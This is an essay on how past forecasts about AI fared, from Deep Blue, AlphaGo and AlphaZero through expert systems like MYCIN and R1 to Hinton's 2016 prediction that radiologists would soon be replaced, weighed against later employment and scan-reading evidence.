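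Deep Blue's chess chips were useless for anything but chess. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated that they processed chess moves as fast as an ordinary computer running three trillion instructions a second. For any other task, Deep Blue had about a three-thousandth of that speed. According to *Into the Deep Blue Yonder*, IBM said its computer would be used for traffic control and internet applications, but IBM meant the ordinary commercial machine that held the chips.

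Deep Blue's developers disagreed about how it related to intelligence. Joe Hoane said after the match that it was "not an artificial intelligence project in any way". Murray Campbell thought chess was a good measure of how effective AI was, according to Wikipedia's *Deep Blue (chess computer)*.

Deep Blue showed that winning at chess does not require general intelligence. Hofstadter and the early optimists had all assumed that it did, though they disagreed about when a computer would become champion. Newell and Simon expected a champion soon, and so saw chess as a quick way to reach the principles behind everything else. Hofstadter thought general intelligence would be very hard to build, so he did not expect a program that could only play chess to become champion. Levy, who was waiting for a conceptual breakthrough, held a weaker version of the assumption that winning required general intelligence.

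It had been reasonable to assume that skill at chess went together with other mental abilities. Until computers played well, every strong player was a person, and people bring the same memory, imagination and patience to chess that they bring to other work. But Shannon had not made this assumption. He advised against designing a chess program "in our own image" and recommended that it rely on calculation more than people do, because computers are fast and accurate but poor at analysis.

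By contrast, later general-purpose AI models could discuss poetry but were weak at chess. Several of them played a chess tournament on the website Kaggle in August 2025. Magnus Carlsen, a former world champion, estimated that the winner, OpenAI's o3, had a rating of about 1,200, the level of a casual club player.

Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think* later quoted Hofstadter as saying, "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" He said its play reveals nothing about how people play. That is correct, but his 1979 prediction was about what a machine would need in order to win.

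### Forecasts after the 1997 match

Some commentators still took the match as evidence about machines in general. In the Washington Examiner's *Be Afraid* (1997), the columnist Charles Krauthammer argued that Deep Blue had passed a Turing test in the second game, meaning that an observer could not have told its play from a person's. He granted that it had passed only for chess. But because Deep Blue's builders had not tried to imitate human thought, he concluded that enough calculation might produce something like intuition in other fields too. He thought a more general intelligence might take decades, and self-awareness perhaps a few centuries more.

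His guess of "decades" was good, but his argument for it was weak. If a machine can produce humanlike chess moves without anything like human thought, those moves are poor evidence that machines will come to think like humans. The calculation also depended on those thousands of hand-chosen features, and nobody had a comparable list for writing a column.

The roboticist Hans Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. He calculated that computers would need about a billion instructions a second to match the human retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take about 100 trillion. Deep Blue's chips did the equivalent of three trillion, roughly a thirtieth of the brain's estimated power. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brain's power to something as strange as chess, so he took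 the close match between Kasparov and Deep Blue as support for his estimate. This support is weak, because a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

Moravec predicted that cheap computers with the power of a brain would appear in the 2020s. His hardware forecast was remarkably good. By the early 2020s, a graphics card costing a couple of thousand dollars could do about 100 trillion simple operations a second. He also assumed that AI would improve about as fast as the hardware available to researchers. That assumption has held up better than most people expected in 1998, although training the leading AI models takes many thousands of such processors and the humanlike robots he had in mind are still uncommon.

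Forecasts about the same skill were easier. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, wrote that a faster chess chip might let a desktop computer or even a laptop beat the world champion. In 2006 the program Deep Fritz beat the champion, Vladimir Kramnik, on a personal computer without a chess chip. The defence analyst John Arquilla (1997), in *What Deep Blue Taught Kasparov*, made a vaguer, hopeful forecast of a "harmonious" relationship in which computers would spur human creativity and people would help machines in return. For some years a person working with a chess program could beat the program alone, but programs then improved so much that the person's help stopped being useful. Professional chess has survived because spectators pay to watch people play.

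### Go

After 1997, people who thought chess had been the wrong test often proposed Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a board of 361 points, trying to surround territory. A player has about 250 legal moves on average, so looking four moves ahead for each side means examining about 15 quintillion positions. Perfect pruning reduces that to about 8 billion, compared with 3 million for chess. The scoring function was a worse problem, because all the stones are worth the same and whether a group is strong or doomed may depend on what happens fifty moves later. McCarthy observed that the ideas that work for chess are inadequate for Go.

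In July 1997 George Johnson wrote in *The New York Times* that a computer's victory over a Go champion would be a sign that AI was starting to become as good as human intelligence. Hofstadter had made the same assumption about chess, and Deep Blue had refuted it two months earlier. Johnson quoted Piet Hut, an astrophysicist who played Go, as saying that it might take a hundred years or longer for a computer to beat humans at Go. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the best Go programs, guessed that it would take ten.

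Less than two years later, in March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one. Lee had expected to win 5–0 or 4–1.

AlphaGo used neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting a very large number of internal settings. One network learned to suggest promising moves from about 30 million positions in games between strong amateurs, then improved by playing against versions of itself. Another learned to estimate who would win from a given position. This gave AlphaGo the scoring function that nobody had been able to write. AlphaGo still searched ahead, but in its earlier match against the European champion it examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov.

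AlphaGo's learning looked much more like a method that could work elsewhere, and the forecasts that followed were broader. During its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, told *The Verge* that smartphone assistants would start to benefit from such learning within two or three years, subtly at first, with a big step change in perhaps five years or more. His timing was good, since the step change came with ChatGPT at the end of 2022. But the new assistants had learned mostly from text, and game-playing had contributed little.

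In 2017 Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who had run Google's business in China, said that AI would replace half of all jobs within ten years. By late 2026 nothing close to that had happened. Lee had already softened this forecast in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*, which opens with AlphaGo's victory over the Chinese champion Ke Jie. He wrote that machines would be technically able to do 40 to 50 per cent of American jobs within ten to twenty years, but that employers would take longer to adopt them.

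### One method for three games

In December 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi without using human games. It began with the rules and random moves, played against itself, and adjusted its network to predict the winner and the moves its search would select. Shannon had suggested in 1950 that a program might adjust its scoring function based on the results of its games, but he thought the methods then available were impractical.

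In 100 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, AlphaZero won 28 and drew the rest. Critics objected that the conditions had handicapped Stockfish. DeepMind later ran a fairer match of 1,000 games, and AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6. It also beat the best shogi program and an earlier version of AlphaGo. In chess, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so it was far better at selecting which positions to examine.

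The result would have surprised Berliner. After Simon died in 2001, Berliner wrote that a program could have played chess in the human style only by learning, as a backgammon program had by playing millions of games against itself. He doubted that anyone would ever try this for chess now that brute force had succeeded.

AlphaZero was good evidence that one method could master several games, which Deep Blue's could not, but it was no evidence that skill at one game carried over to another. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, starting from random settings, and the network that had mastered chess could not play Go. Learning chess therefore did not make Go quicker to learn, whereas a person who plays chess well can use that skill to pick up shogi quickly.

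The method also required programmers to supply exact rules, so that the computer could simulate any sequence of moves, and every game had to end in a definite result. Most office work has neither exact rules nor a definite result. Both players could also see the whole board, which is not true of poker or most negotiations. AlphaZero played about 44 million games of chess against itself during training, which would take a person playing ten games a day about 12,000 years.

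Later systems relaxed some of these requirements. In 2019 DeepMind's MuZero learned the same three games and a set of video games without being given the rules to use in its search. Formal mathematics meets the requirement for a definite result because a computer can check a proof. DeepMind's AlphaProof combined AlphaZero's way of learning with a language model and wrote its proofs in Lean. In 2024 AlphaProof and a separate geometry program together solved enough International Mathematical Olympiad problems to reach silver-medal standard.

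## Expert systems, 1975 to 1990

The builders of expert systems in the 1970s and 1980s got if-then rules by interviewing specialists and put them into a fairly simple program that learned nothing by itself. Lighthill had complained that AI programs succeeded only when people put in such knowledge. The builders agreed and made supplying it their method. AlphaZero later worked in almost the opposite way, learning by playing, with no human advice beyond the rules of the game.

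### From a blood sample to a certainty factor

The best-known expert system was MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University built in the 1970s to help doctors choose antibiotics for serious infections. A doctor often has to start treatment before the laboratory has identified the bacteria, so MYCIN had to reason from incomplete evidence. Shortliffe (1976) explains how in *Details of the Consultation System*.

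Under one rule, if an organism grown in the laboratory from a patient's sample is gram-negative (it does not keep the violet dye in a standard stain), is rod-shaped and grows in air, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria that includes *E. coli*. The 0.8 is a certainty factor, on a scale from −1, for a statement the evidence has disproved, to +1, for one known to be true.

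To recommend a drug for a feverish patient with bacteria in the blood, MYCIN first had to identify the organism. It worked backwards, much as the Logic Theorist did, starting with rules that had conclusions about organisms and then trying to establish their conditions from other rules or the doctor's answers. In Shortliffe's example, the stain is certainly negative (1.0), the shape is probably a rod (0.8), and growth in air is less certain (0.6). All three conditions have to hold, so MYCIN used the lowest number, 0.6, as its confidence in the three together. It then multiplied this by the rule's own certainty, 0.8, to get a certainty of 0.48 that the organism was one of the Enterobacteriaceae. If any condition had scored 0.2 or less, MYCIN would have dropped the rule.

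When two rules supported the same conclusion, MYCIN combined their positive factors X and Y as X + Y(1 − X), according to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, so a second rule contributing 0.4 would raise 0.48 to about 0.69. MYCIN used the result in further rules to narrow down the organism and pick drugs. A doctor could type "WHY" to ask the reason for a question, and MYCIN would display the rule it was trying to apply.

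With this formula, ten rules that each contribute only 0.2 combine to give 0.89, even if all ten depend on the same fact. MYCIN's builders knew about this weakness but found that it did little harm, because the program had to find a group of likely organisms to treat rather than the single best diagnosis. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, Heckerman and Shortliffe later recommended a replacement based on probability theory.

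### Ten cases of meningitis

Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, tested MYCIN more carefully than most AI researchers had tested their programs. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked chose ten difficult cases of meningitis from a county hospital's records. MYCIN, five infectious-disease specialists on Stanford's faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment for every case from a written summary. Including the treatment the patient had actually received, there were ten prescriptions per case.

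Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one of the prescribers was a computer program. They rated MYCIN's choice acceptable 65% of the time, compared with an average of 55.5% for the five faculty specialists (range 42.5% to 62.5%) and 30% for the student. MYCIN covered every treatable organism, whereas two of the five faculty specialists each missed one.

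These results are good evidence that MYCIN chose drugs about as well as specialists did, but poor evidence that it chose better, because it led the best faculty member by only two ratings out of 80 and there were only ten cases. The low scores all round also show how much the experts disagreed with one another. The test covered only the part of a doctor's work that comes after someone has examined the patient and written up the findings.

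### Why no hospital used it

MYCIN never ran on a hospital ward. Its builders had planned to test it there, but they largely stopped work on its medical knowledge in 1978, before the evaluation was published. *Major Lessons from This Work* gives their reasons. A consultation usually meant typing answers to 50 or 60 questions, some of them about laboratory results already stored on other computers in the same building. Doctors could not enter the important facts at the start but had to wait for the relevant questions. Most preferred to phone a specialist. The program ran only on expensive machines that hospitals did not have, and its knowledge was too limited outside a few kinds of infection to justify the cost.

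The builders had believed that the world would adopt a good solution to an important medical problem. "In retrospect, that was naive," they wrote. In terms of the bundle model, they had automated one task in a doctor's job without making it easy to separate from the others. The doctor still had to gather the evidence and was still legally responsible for the prescription.

### R1 and the commercial boom

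The first great commercial success among expert systems was R1, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). DEC sold its VAX computers as collections of parts, and R1 made sure that each order was complete and that the parts would fit together. DEC started using the program in 1980 and renamed it XCON. By 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year, according to a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig that Muehlhauser quotes. That was an excellent return on one program, but only about half of one per cent of DEC's revenue.

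R1 had advantages that MYCIN lacked. The order was already in a computer, so users did not have to answer 60 questions, as they did with MYCIN. DEC had also designed every part, so its catalogue listed nearly everything R1 could encounter, whereas no one has a comparable catalogue of what can be wrong with a patient.

Other companies followed quickly. By 1988 DEC was using 40 expert systems, and the chemical company DuPont had 100 in use and 500 in development. DuPont's systems saved an estimated $10 million a year, or about $100,000 each if the estimate covers only those in use. According to Russell and Norvig, the whole AI industry, which also included robots, vision systems and specialised computers, grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

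Trappl (1986), in *Impacts of Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that people had probably developed more than 1,000 expert systems. Far fewer were in regular use. At a 1984 conference panel, transcribed in *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), an audience member complained that R1 was "fast becoming ancient history" and asked which other systems were working. McDermott named several but admitted he did not know how much owners outside DEC used theirs.

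### Japan's Fifth Generation

In 1981 the Japanese government announced a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers. The four earlier generations were based on vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and very large integrated circuits. The new machines would have many processors working at the same time and would draw logical conclusions from large stores of knowledge. They were also supposed to converse in ordinary language and understand pictures. One early target was a translation system that would have a vocabulary of 100,000 words and do 90% of the work, leaving the rest to people.

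The project started with $45 million for three years, which was modest compared with the foreign response. Trappl lists a $300 million British programme, a $1.5 billion European programme that was only partly about AI, and a US Defense Department request for $600 million, mostly for AI. A group of American companies founded a joint research firm, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), whose AI and computer-design project was to receive $15 million a year for ten years.

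By 1992 the Japanese researchers had built working parallel computers, the largest with 512 processors, and had trained many young computer scientists. But the machines had hardly any customers, partly because ordinary computers had become so much faster, and they did not converse or translate as planned. Wikipedia's *AI winter* describes the "quiet disappearance" of the project's original goals in the 1990s. Those goals were an overforecast of the other-skill kind. Faster hardware let a computer draw logical conclusions more quickly, but people still had to supply the knowledge it drew them from.

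### Forecasts about work

In *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income* (1984), Nils Nilsson, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International and a recent president of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, argued that AI would drastically reduce the need for human toil. This forecast depended on machines gaining other skills. Many AI scientists, he wrote, were convinced that machines would match the human mind and then overtake it, within fifty years at the latest and perhaps within twenty. He thought people should welcome the reduced need for work, since most of them would rather do something other than their present jobs, but they needed the income.

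Several readers objected in letters to *AI Magazine*, which printed them with Nilsson's answer. David Drager of the University of Pennsylvania pointed out that after fifty years of great progress in automation, many more people had jobs than in the 1930s. Robert Park of Ohio thought a machine would probably never master a language as a small child does, just by listening and watching. Joop Schopman of Utrecht also doubted that machines would rival human abilities, but he expected enormous unemployment anyway, because industrial efficiency would grow faster than people's needs. Nilsson replied that he had claimed only that technology was "likely to mean unemployment", and that this need not be bad. He suggested that factory workers might gladly vote to automate if the extra production paid them an income.

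The economists Wassily Leontief and Faye Duchin made a more precise forecast, using a model of the American economy that recorded what each industry bought from the others and how many workers of each kind it needed. They specified the goods to be produced, then calculated the labour required with and without the spread of computers and robots. They found that automation would save about 10% of the labour otherwise needed to produce the same goods in 2000. That is about half a per cent a year, which ordinary growth in demand could offset. Leontief, a Nobel laureate, was gloomier than this forecast. In 1983 he compared workers to farm horses, whose role tractors had first reduced and then eliminated.

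Simon still disagreed with forecasts of mass unemployment. He had used comparative advantage to argue against them since 1960, and in 1977 he wrote in *Science* that full employment was possible at any level of technology.

American employment rose from 105 million in 1984 to 137 million in 2000, while unemployment fell from 7.5% to 4%. Leontief and Duchin had compared two ways of producing the same goods, but the economy was producing about 70% more by 2000, so these figures do not refute their forecast. Their forecasts for occupations are easier to check. They expected clerical workers to fall from about 18% of the workforce in 1978 to about 11% in 2000. The share fell only to around 14%, though changes in how the government classified occupations make the comparison rough. Physicians had supplied the medical knowledge in MYCIN, and the number employed grew from about 520,000 in 1983 to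 about 720,000 in 2000.

Simon's view fits these figures best, but they hardly test Nilsson's. Nilsson expected the need for human work to collapse once machines could match human mental abilities, and by 2000 they were nowhere near doing so. The twenty-year date he reported passed without any such machine. The fifty-year date is 2034, which seems much less far-fetched in 2026 than it did in 1990, though expert systems will have contributed very little if it proves right.

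### Narrow tools or general automation

How much people expected in the 1980s is disputed. Muehlhauser concludes that the excitement was mainly about narrow tools that companies could sell, and most of the evidence about companies supports him. In a collection of published forecasts of human-level AI, he found only three from 1971 to 1992. All three extrapolated the growth of computing power and had little to do with expert systems.

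Press coverage was more cautious than its headlines suggest. A 1982 article in *Fortune* began by comparing true machine intelligence with the Industrial Revolution, but most of it described how hard it was to get even simple programs to work. It also warned readers about the first-step fallacy by name. Two years later the same writer reported that proponents imagined a system that would combine the knowledge of many medical specialists and outperform any doctor. The writer called this a fantasy that was "years and years away".

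Nilsson's paper is the best evidence on the other side. He was a leader of the field writing in its own magazine, and he attributed the belief in human-level machines to "many" of his colleagues. A collection of dated forecasts would easily miss people who held such a belief but never published a date. But Nilsson gave no count, and he reported a belief about AI in general, which does not show that anyone inferred human-level AI from the success of R1.

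Some customers apparently made a cruder version of that inference. At the 1984 panel, Roger Schank of Yale University described a property developer with a doctorate in biology who wanted to build an industrial park for expert-system companies and thought that an expert system already contained everything a person knew. John McDermott, by contrast, had met people who believed that computers could do almost anything but became cautious when he asked how a program might help in their own work. None of them expected a machine to replace them within a week or two. The expectations were real but rather vague, and people seldom acted on them. Committed funding went mostly to narrow systems, with the Fifth Generation as the major exception.

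### The limits of hand-written rules

The method behind MYCIN transferred to other fields, within limits. Its builders removed the medical rules and kept the reasoning program, which they called EMYCIN. With new rules, it could interpret lung tests, advise engineers or give tax advice. It suited problems that involved weighing a fixed set of facts and choosing from a list of possible answers, but not planning or monitoring a patient whose condition kept changing. The builders compared EMYCIN with earlier attempts at a general problem solver, but they meant its generality to be "strongly bounded".

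Each new field also needed new rules, and writing them took the most work. The builders called this "the critical bottleneck". Specialists could not simply recite what they knew, so a programmer usually had to show them the program's mistakes on particular cases, ask what had gone wrong, add or change a rule, and try again. When specialists used different concepts, the team had no method for reconciling them, so it put one person in charge of keeping the rules consistent. Attempts to let specialists enter rules without a programmer mostly failed. The team also considered having a program read medical journals, but concluded that simplifying the articles for it would take as much effort as writing the rules.

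DEC kept introducing new products, so R1 needed new rules even after it was running. By 1987 it had about 6,200 rules. Engineers who studied it reported that about half of them changed every year and that changing them was getting harder. A rule that was correct by itself could interfere with others written years earlier.

MYCIN was also unreliable just outside its field. As a test, John McCarthy once entered that a sample of amniotic fluid, which surrounds a baby in the womb, had come from a male patient. MYCIN accepted the entry. It had about 500 rules on infections by then, but no general knowledge about men and women that would have let it reject the answer. In a 1984 article, McCarthy gave the more worrying example of a patient with cholera, for whom he wrote that MYCIN would recommend two weeks of an antibiotic and nothing else. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would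 probably have died of the disease long before then.

A human specialist who works outside their speciality gets worse gradually and usually notices. MYCIN gave no sign when a case was outside its speciality, so its good results on meningitis could mislead a user about how far to trust it. Its rules also left out most of the reasons behind them. MYCIN generally treated a causal claim, such as "streptomycin can cause deafness", as the same sort of association as a statistical pattern, such as the link between crowded housing and meningitis outbreaks. Its builders discovered how much was missing when they tried to teach students with the rules, which were enough for choosing drugs but not for understanding the choice.

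In 1984 Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at MCC, set out to write the universal encyclopedia that Bar-Hillel had dismissed as hopeless. Over the following decades, people employed by his project, Cyc, wrote down millions of common-sense facts, such as that a person cannot be in two places at once. Cyc had some uses, but it never acquired the common sense of a child. Systems that learn from examples, later including those that read medical scans, avoided the need to write everything down.

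### The warning of an AI winter

Researchers had worried about the boom well before it ended. At a 1984 panel in Austin, Texas, during the field's main American conference, the chairman, Drew McDermott of Yale, spoke of "deep unease" among colleagues who had been in AI for more than about four years. In the worst case he imagined, within five years the American military's AI programme would collapse, the Fifth Generation and every new company would fail, and researchers would rename their projects to avoid the words "artificial intelligence". Some people were already calling this the "AI Winter". McDermott thought neither this nor a milder version was very likely, but he wanted researchers to discipline themselves and educate the public to prevent it.

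Schank was more alarmed. Large companies were setting up AI groups faster than universities could train people to work in them, and many of the new recruits had only read a book on the subject. He said that when the groups produced less than their companies expected, the companies would complain to the government officials who paid for research. He also admitted that a colleague had warned him ten years earlier that he was promising too much. Schank had thought he could do it all in ten years, but now he thought fifty might not be enough.

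Others on the panel were calmer. John McDermott doubted that disappointed customers would abandon a technology that had given them something useful. Ron Ohlander, who represented the Defense Department's research agency, expected a "shakeout" among companies but thought government funding would probably increase. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University predicted an "AI dusk" instead. He worried most about the belief that the field needed only more of the same, such as faster machines running 30,000 rules.

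The downturn that followed was close to the milder winter that Drew McDermott had thought unlikely. In 1987 the market for specialised AI computers collapsed, mainly because cheaper general-purpose machines had begun to run the same programs equally well. The military's AI programme cancelled new spending the following year. Many of the new companies closed, and the Fifth Generation ended in 1992 without a successor on the same scale. John McDermott was right that useful systems would keep their customers. R1 kept configuring computers for years, and programmers still write if-then rules for jobs such as checking tax returns and screening loan applications, though hardly anyone now calls such programs artificial intelligence.

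## Image recognition and the forecast that radiologists would be replaced

Expert systems could use only what specialists had put into words, and few people can explain exactly how they recognise a face or a tumour. Programs that learn from labelled examples don't need that explanation. If hand-written rules had been the main reason the forecasts of the 1980s failed, forecasts about learning systems should have turned out better.

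Image recognition improved suddenly in 2012, in a contest called ImageNet that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li had started two years earlier. Each program learned from more than a million labelled photographs and then had to name the objects in new ones. Most entrants relied on visual features that people had designed. Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, doctoral students of Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto, entered a neural network called AlexNet that learned its own features. Its five guesses included the right label for about 85% of the photographs, compared with about 74% for the best rival. Hinton recalled in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI* that this "made a huge impact". The same method could learn to read medical scans, given enough labelled scans.

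### "Stop training radiologists now"

Hinton made the forecast at a machine-learning conference in Toronto in 2016. Kawthalkar's *Should I have become a radiologist?* gives the date as 24 November. Hinton compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff and not yet looked down. Wachter's *Premature Autopsy* quotes him as saying that "we should stop training radiologists now", because deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) would obviously do better than radiologists within five years. When he repeated the claim to Mukherjee (2017), in *AI versus MD*, he added, "It might be ten years." The ten years, counted from the conference, ended in November 2026.

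The economist Joshua Gans was in the room and remembers that nobody on stage objected. Gans separates Hinton's prediction, which was about reading images, from his advice to stop training people. Hinton was as well qualified as anyone to make the prediction, which was a same-skill forecast, but his advice depended on a labour forecast, which required knowing what radiologists do all day. American radiologists spend five or six years in specialist training, so the people he was warning would have qualified at about the time he expected machines to overtake them.

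His forecast about reading scans came partly true. Mousa reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that in 2017 CheXNet, a model trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays, detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists. In October 2026 the radiology news site AuntMinnie reported that an AI system was on par with radiologists at finding prostate cancer on MRI scans. But a radiologist has to notice any abnormality on a scan, and most of the programs Mousa describes look for a single condition in one type of image, so these results do not show that machines are better than radiologists at reading scans in general.

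Hinton has since revised the forecast. He told Lohr (2025), in *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon*, that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. This is hard to reconcile with his advice, or with his remark in 2016 that there were already plenty of radiologists. He was franker in June 2026, in Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026). He said his idea of a radiologist had come from a former student who "didn't particularly like people" and had taken a job just interpreting scans. He also said he had not considered that cheaper reading would lead to more scans. He still expects AI to read nearly all of them eventually. According to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, he thinks his timeline was off by about a factor of three, which would move the five-year deadline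 to about 2031.

### Radiologists ten years later

The number of American radiologists rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, according to a study of Medicare data reported by ITN (2024). An economist interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, estimated slower growth of about 10% over the past decade. Radiologists earned an average of $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs, 1,470 of them listed for more than 60 days. American hospitals offered 1,241 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2026, 31 more than the year before, and filled 97.6% of them, according to Synthesis Health's *AI Helps Radiology. Does It Help Radiologists?* (2026).

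Britain had the equivalent of 4,396 full-time consultant radiologists at the end of 2025, 4.3% more than a year earlier, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*. The College estimates that the country needs another 2,313, a shortfall of 32%. It campaigns for more posts, so its estimate of need deserves some caution. Despite Hinton's advice, eleven young doctors competed for each British training place in 2025, up from about four in 2013.

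The number of approved AI tools has grown at the same time. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) listed 1,614 medical devices that use AI in September 2026, about three-quarters of them for radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). But approval is weaker evidence of how well a tool works than it may seem. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports that 1,376 of the 1,430 devices on the list at the end of 2025 had come through a streamlined procedure, which usually lets a maker show only that a tool performs as well as one already on sale. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found registered trials that followed patients forward in time for only 0.3% of the radiology tools, according to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*.

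Three-quarters of British radiology departments had some form of AI in 2025, and more than half used it to help interpret images. Nearly three-quarters of the departments using it for interpretation told the Royal College of Radiologists that it had made no difference to their workload.

### From test scans to hospital scans

One reason is that a program's score in a study often overstates how well it will do elsewhere. Mousa reports that accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from a different hospital, which may use other equipment or treat other kinds of patient. Of the models approved in 2024 whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38% were tested on data from only one hospital. Studies also tend to use clear scans with an undisputed diagnosis. One radiologist told Mousa about a program that mistook surgical staples for bleeding because of the bright streaks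 they make in the image.

Systems that learn from examples have particular trouble with rare conditions, because few examples exist. Developers have concentrated on common conditions. Stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60% of the models but only a minority of American scans. Learning from data therefore removed the need to write rules, but developers still had to collect knowledge one condition at a time, which had also slowed the builders of MYCIN.

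Doctors may also work worse with a program than without it. In a 2004 study, specialists who read mammograms (breast X-rays) with computer prompts found barely half of the cancers, while a second group found 68% on the same films without prompts. Many in the first group seem to have assumed that a film without a prompt was clean. Another study compared clinics with and without such software, using about 430,000 mammograms taken between 1998 and 2002. The seven clinics that adopted it did 20% more biopsies but did not find more cancer. These programs were much cruder than current ones, but they too had done well in controlled trials. By 2010, American clinics were using them on about 74% of mammograms.

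Even a hospital that trusted a program completely would have trouble letting it read scans alone. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that America's public insurance programmes pay for a reading only if a licensed physician makes the final interpretation. Many malpractice insurers refuse to cover a diagnosis that software makes by itself, because one faulty program could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed.

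### How much labour would automatic reading save?

In the autumn of 2012, an observer followed 14 radiologists at three hospitals in the Vancouver area for about 154 hours. *Radiologists spend only a third of their time reading images* (Yee, 2013) reports that they spent 36.4% of their time interpreting images and 12.7% deciding how to carry out scans that other doctors had requested. Another 43.8% went to work such as supervising scans, performing procedures, teaching and advising colleagues, and 7.1% was personal time.

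If a machine took over all the interpretation and nobody needed to check its work, a group of 100 radiologists would have enough work for 100 − 36.4 = 63.6 people. If the number of scans then grew by 57%, and the rest of the work grew in proportion, hospitals would need all 100 again, since 100 / 63.6 is about 1.57. The number of complex scans in Britain grew by 5.9% a year from 2020 to 2025. At that rate, growth of 57% would take about eight years.

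The answer depends heavily on the share of their time radiologists spend reading images. The Royal College puts it at 48%. Langlotz (2025) uses 66.7% in *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce*, but that figure includes time spent performing procedures.

| Estimate | Share of time automated | Radiologists still needed, out of 100 | Growth in scans that would restore all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
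| Yee | 36.4% | 64 | 57% |
| Royal College of Radiologists | 48% | 52 | 92% |
| Langlotz | 66.7% | 33 | 200% |

A radiologist who does almost nothing but read scans, like Hinton's former student, would have hardly any work left. The calculation also overstates the work left for other radiologists by assuming that their other work grows as fast as the number of scans, since a department that doubles its scans probably won't double its teaching.

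Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, made a more realistic estimate by judging how much each of 15 uses of AI would affect each of a radiologist's tasks. He projects that AI could reduce radiologists' working hours by 33% within five years, with a range from 14% to 49%. Most of the reduction would come from programs that draft reports and from letting AI handle some normal X-rays and mammograms on its own. For many of the other uses, he had no published measurements and relied on his own judgment.

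He concludes that growth in scanning will probably more than make up for the saving, but by his own figures it would fall somewhat short if past growth continued. Scans would have to increase by 49% in five years to offset a 33% cut. He cites a near doubling of CT, MRI and similar scans over the past decade, which works out at about 41% in five years. The present shortage of radiologists could absorb the difference, and he expects many hospitals to adopt only some of the tools, which would make the saving smaller. But if demand slowed, the same saving would lead to job losses. The economists David Cutler and Lev Klarnet argue that American imaging is already slowing, according to RT Medical's *Are Imaging Volumes Really Declining?*, although radiologists dispute this.

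Demand for imaging has previously grown faster than radiologists' productivity. When Vancouver General Hospital replaced film with digital images, its radiologists became 27% more productive with plain X-rays and 98% more productive with CT scans within a year, and the hospital laid none of them off. Mousa notes that imaging per insured patient in the United States rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008, partly because quicker results gave doctors more reasons to order a scan.

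### The case that Hinton was early

The evidence that machines can read some scans without a radiologist is now fairly strong. Langlotz cites studies in which AI classified up to half of screening mammograms, and up to 40% of outpatient X-rays, as almost certainly normal. When people read only the rest, overall accuracy was at least as good as when they read everything. In Sweden's MASAI trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists who used AI to decide which mammograms needed a second reader did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, though a person still looked at every mammogram.

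A few tools already work alone. IDx-DR examines photographs of the back of the eye for damage caused by diabetes, and the FDA allows it to work without a doctor. It accepts only adults who have not already been diagnosed with such damage, and it refers the patient to a specialist if the photograph is poor. MYCIN had no such way of recognising cases it should not handle. The manufacturer of IDx-DR also agrees to pay for harm caused by the program's mistakes if the clinic followed the instructions, so a company confident in its program can remove the obstacle of liability by accepting it. European regulators have allowed a program called ChestLink to report on healthy chest X-rays by itself since 2022.

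General-purpose models, which aren't built to detect a single condition, have meanwhile begun to read scans. *Radiology's Last Exam* (Datta et al., 2025) tested several on 50 difficult cases. Qualified radiologists diagnosed 83% correctly, trainees 45%, and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. Within a few months Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 51%, and both models are now a year old.

Some hospital managers think the remaining obstacles are mostly legal. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* quotes Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, as saying in 2026 that AI could already replace a great many radiologists. David Lubarsky, who heads another New York hospital group, made the narrower claim that AI is right 99.97% of the time about low-risk patients whose scans show essentially nothing, according to Rad AI's *Radiologists Aren't Being Replaced by AI*. Both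 men's hospitals would save money by employing fewer radiologists, while Rad AI sells software to radiologists. Lubarsky's figure doesn't show how often a program would wrongly put a sick patient in the low-risk group.

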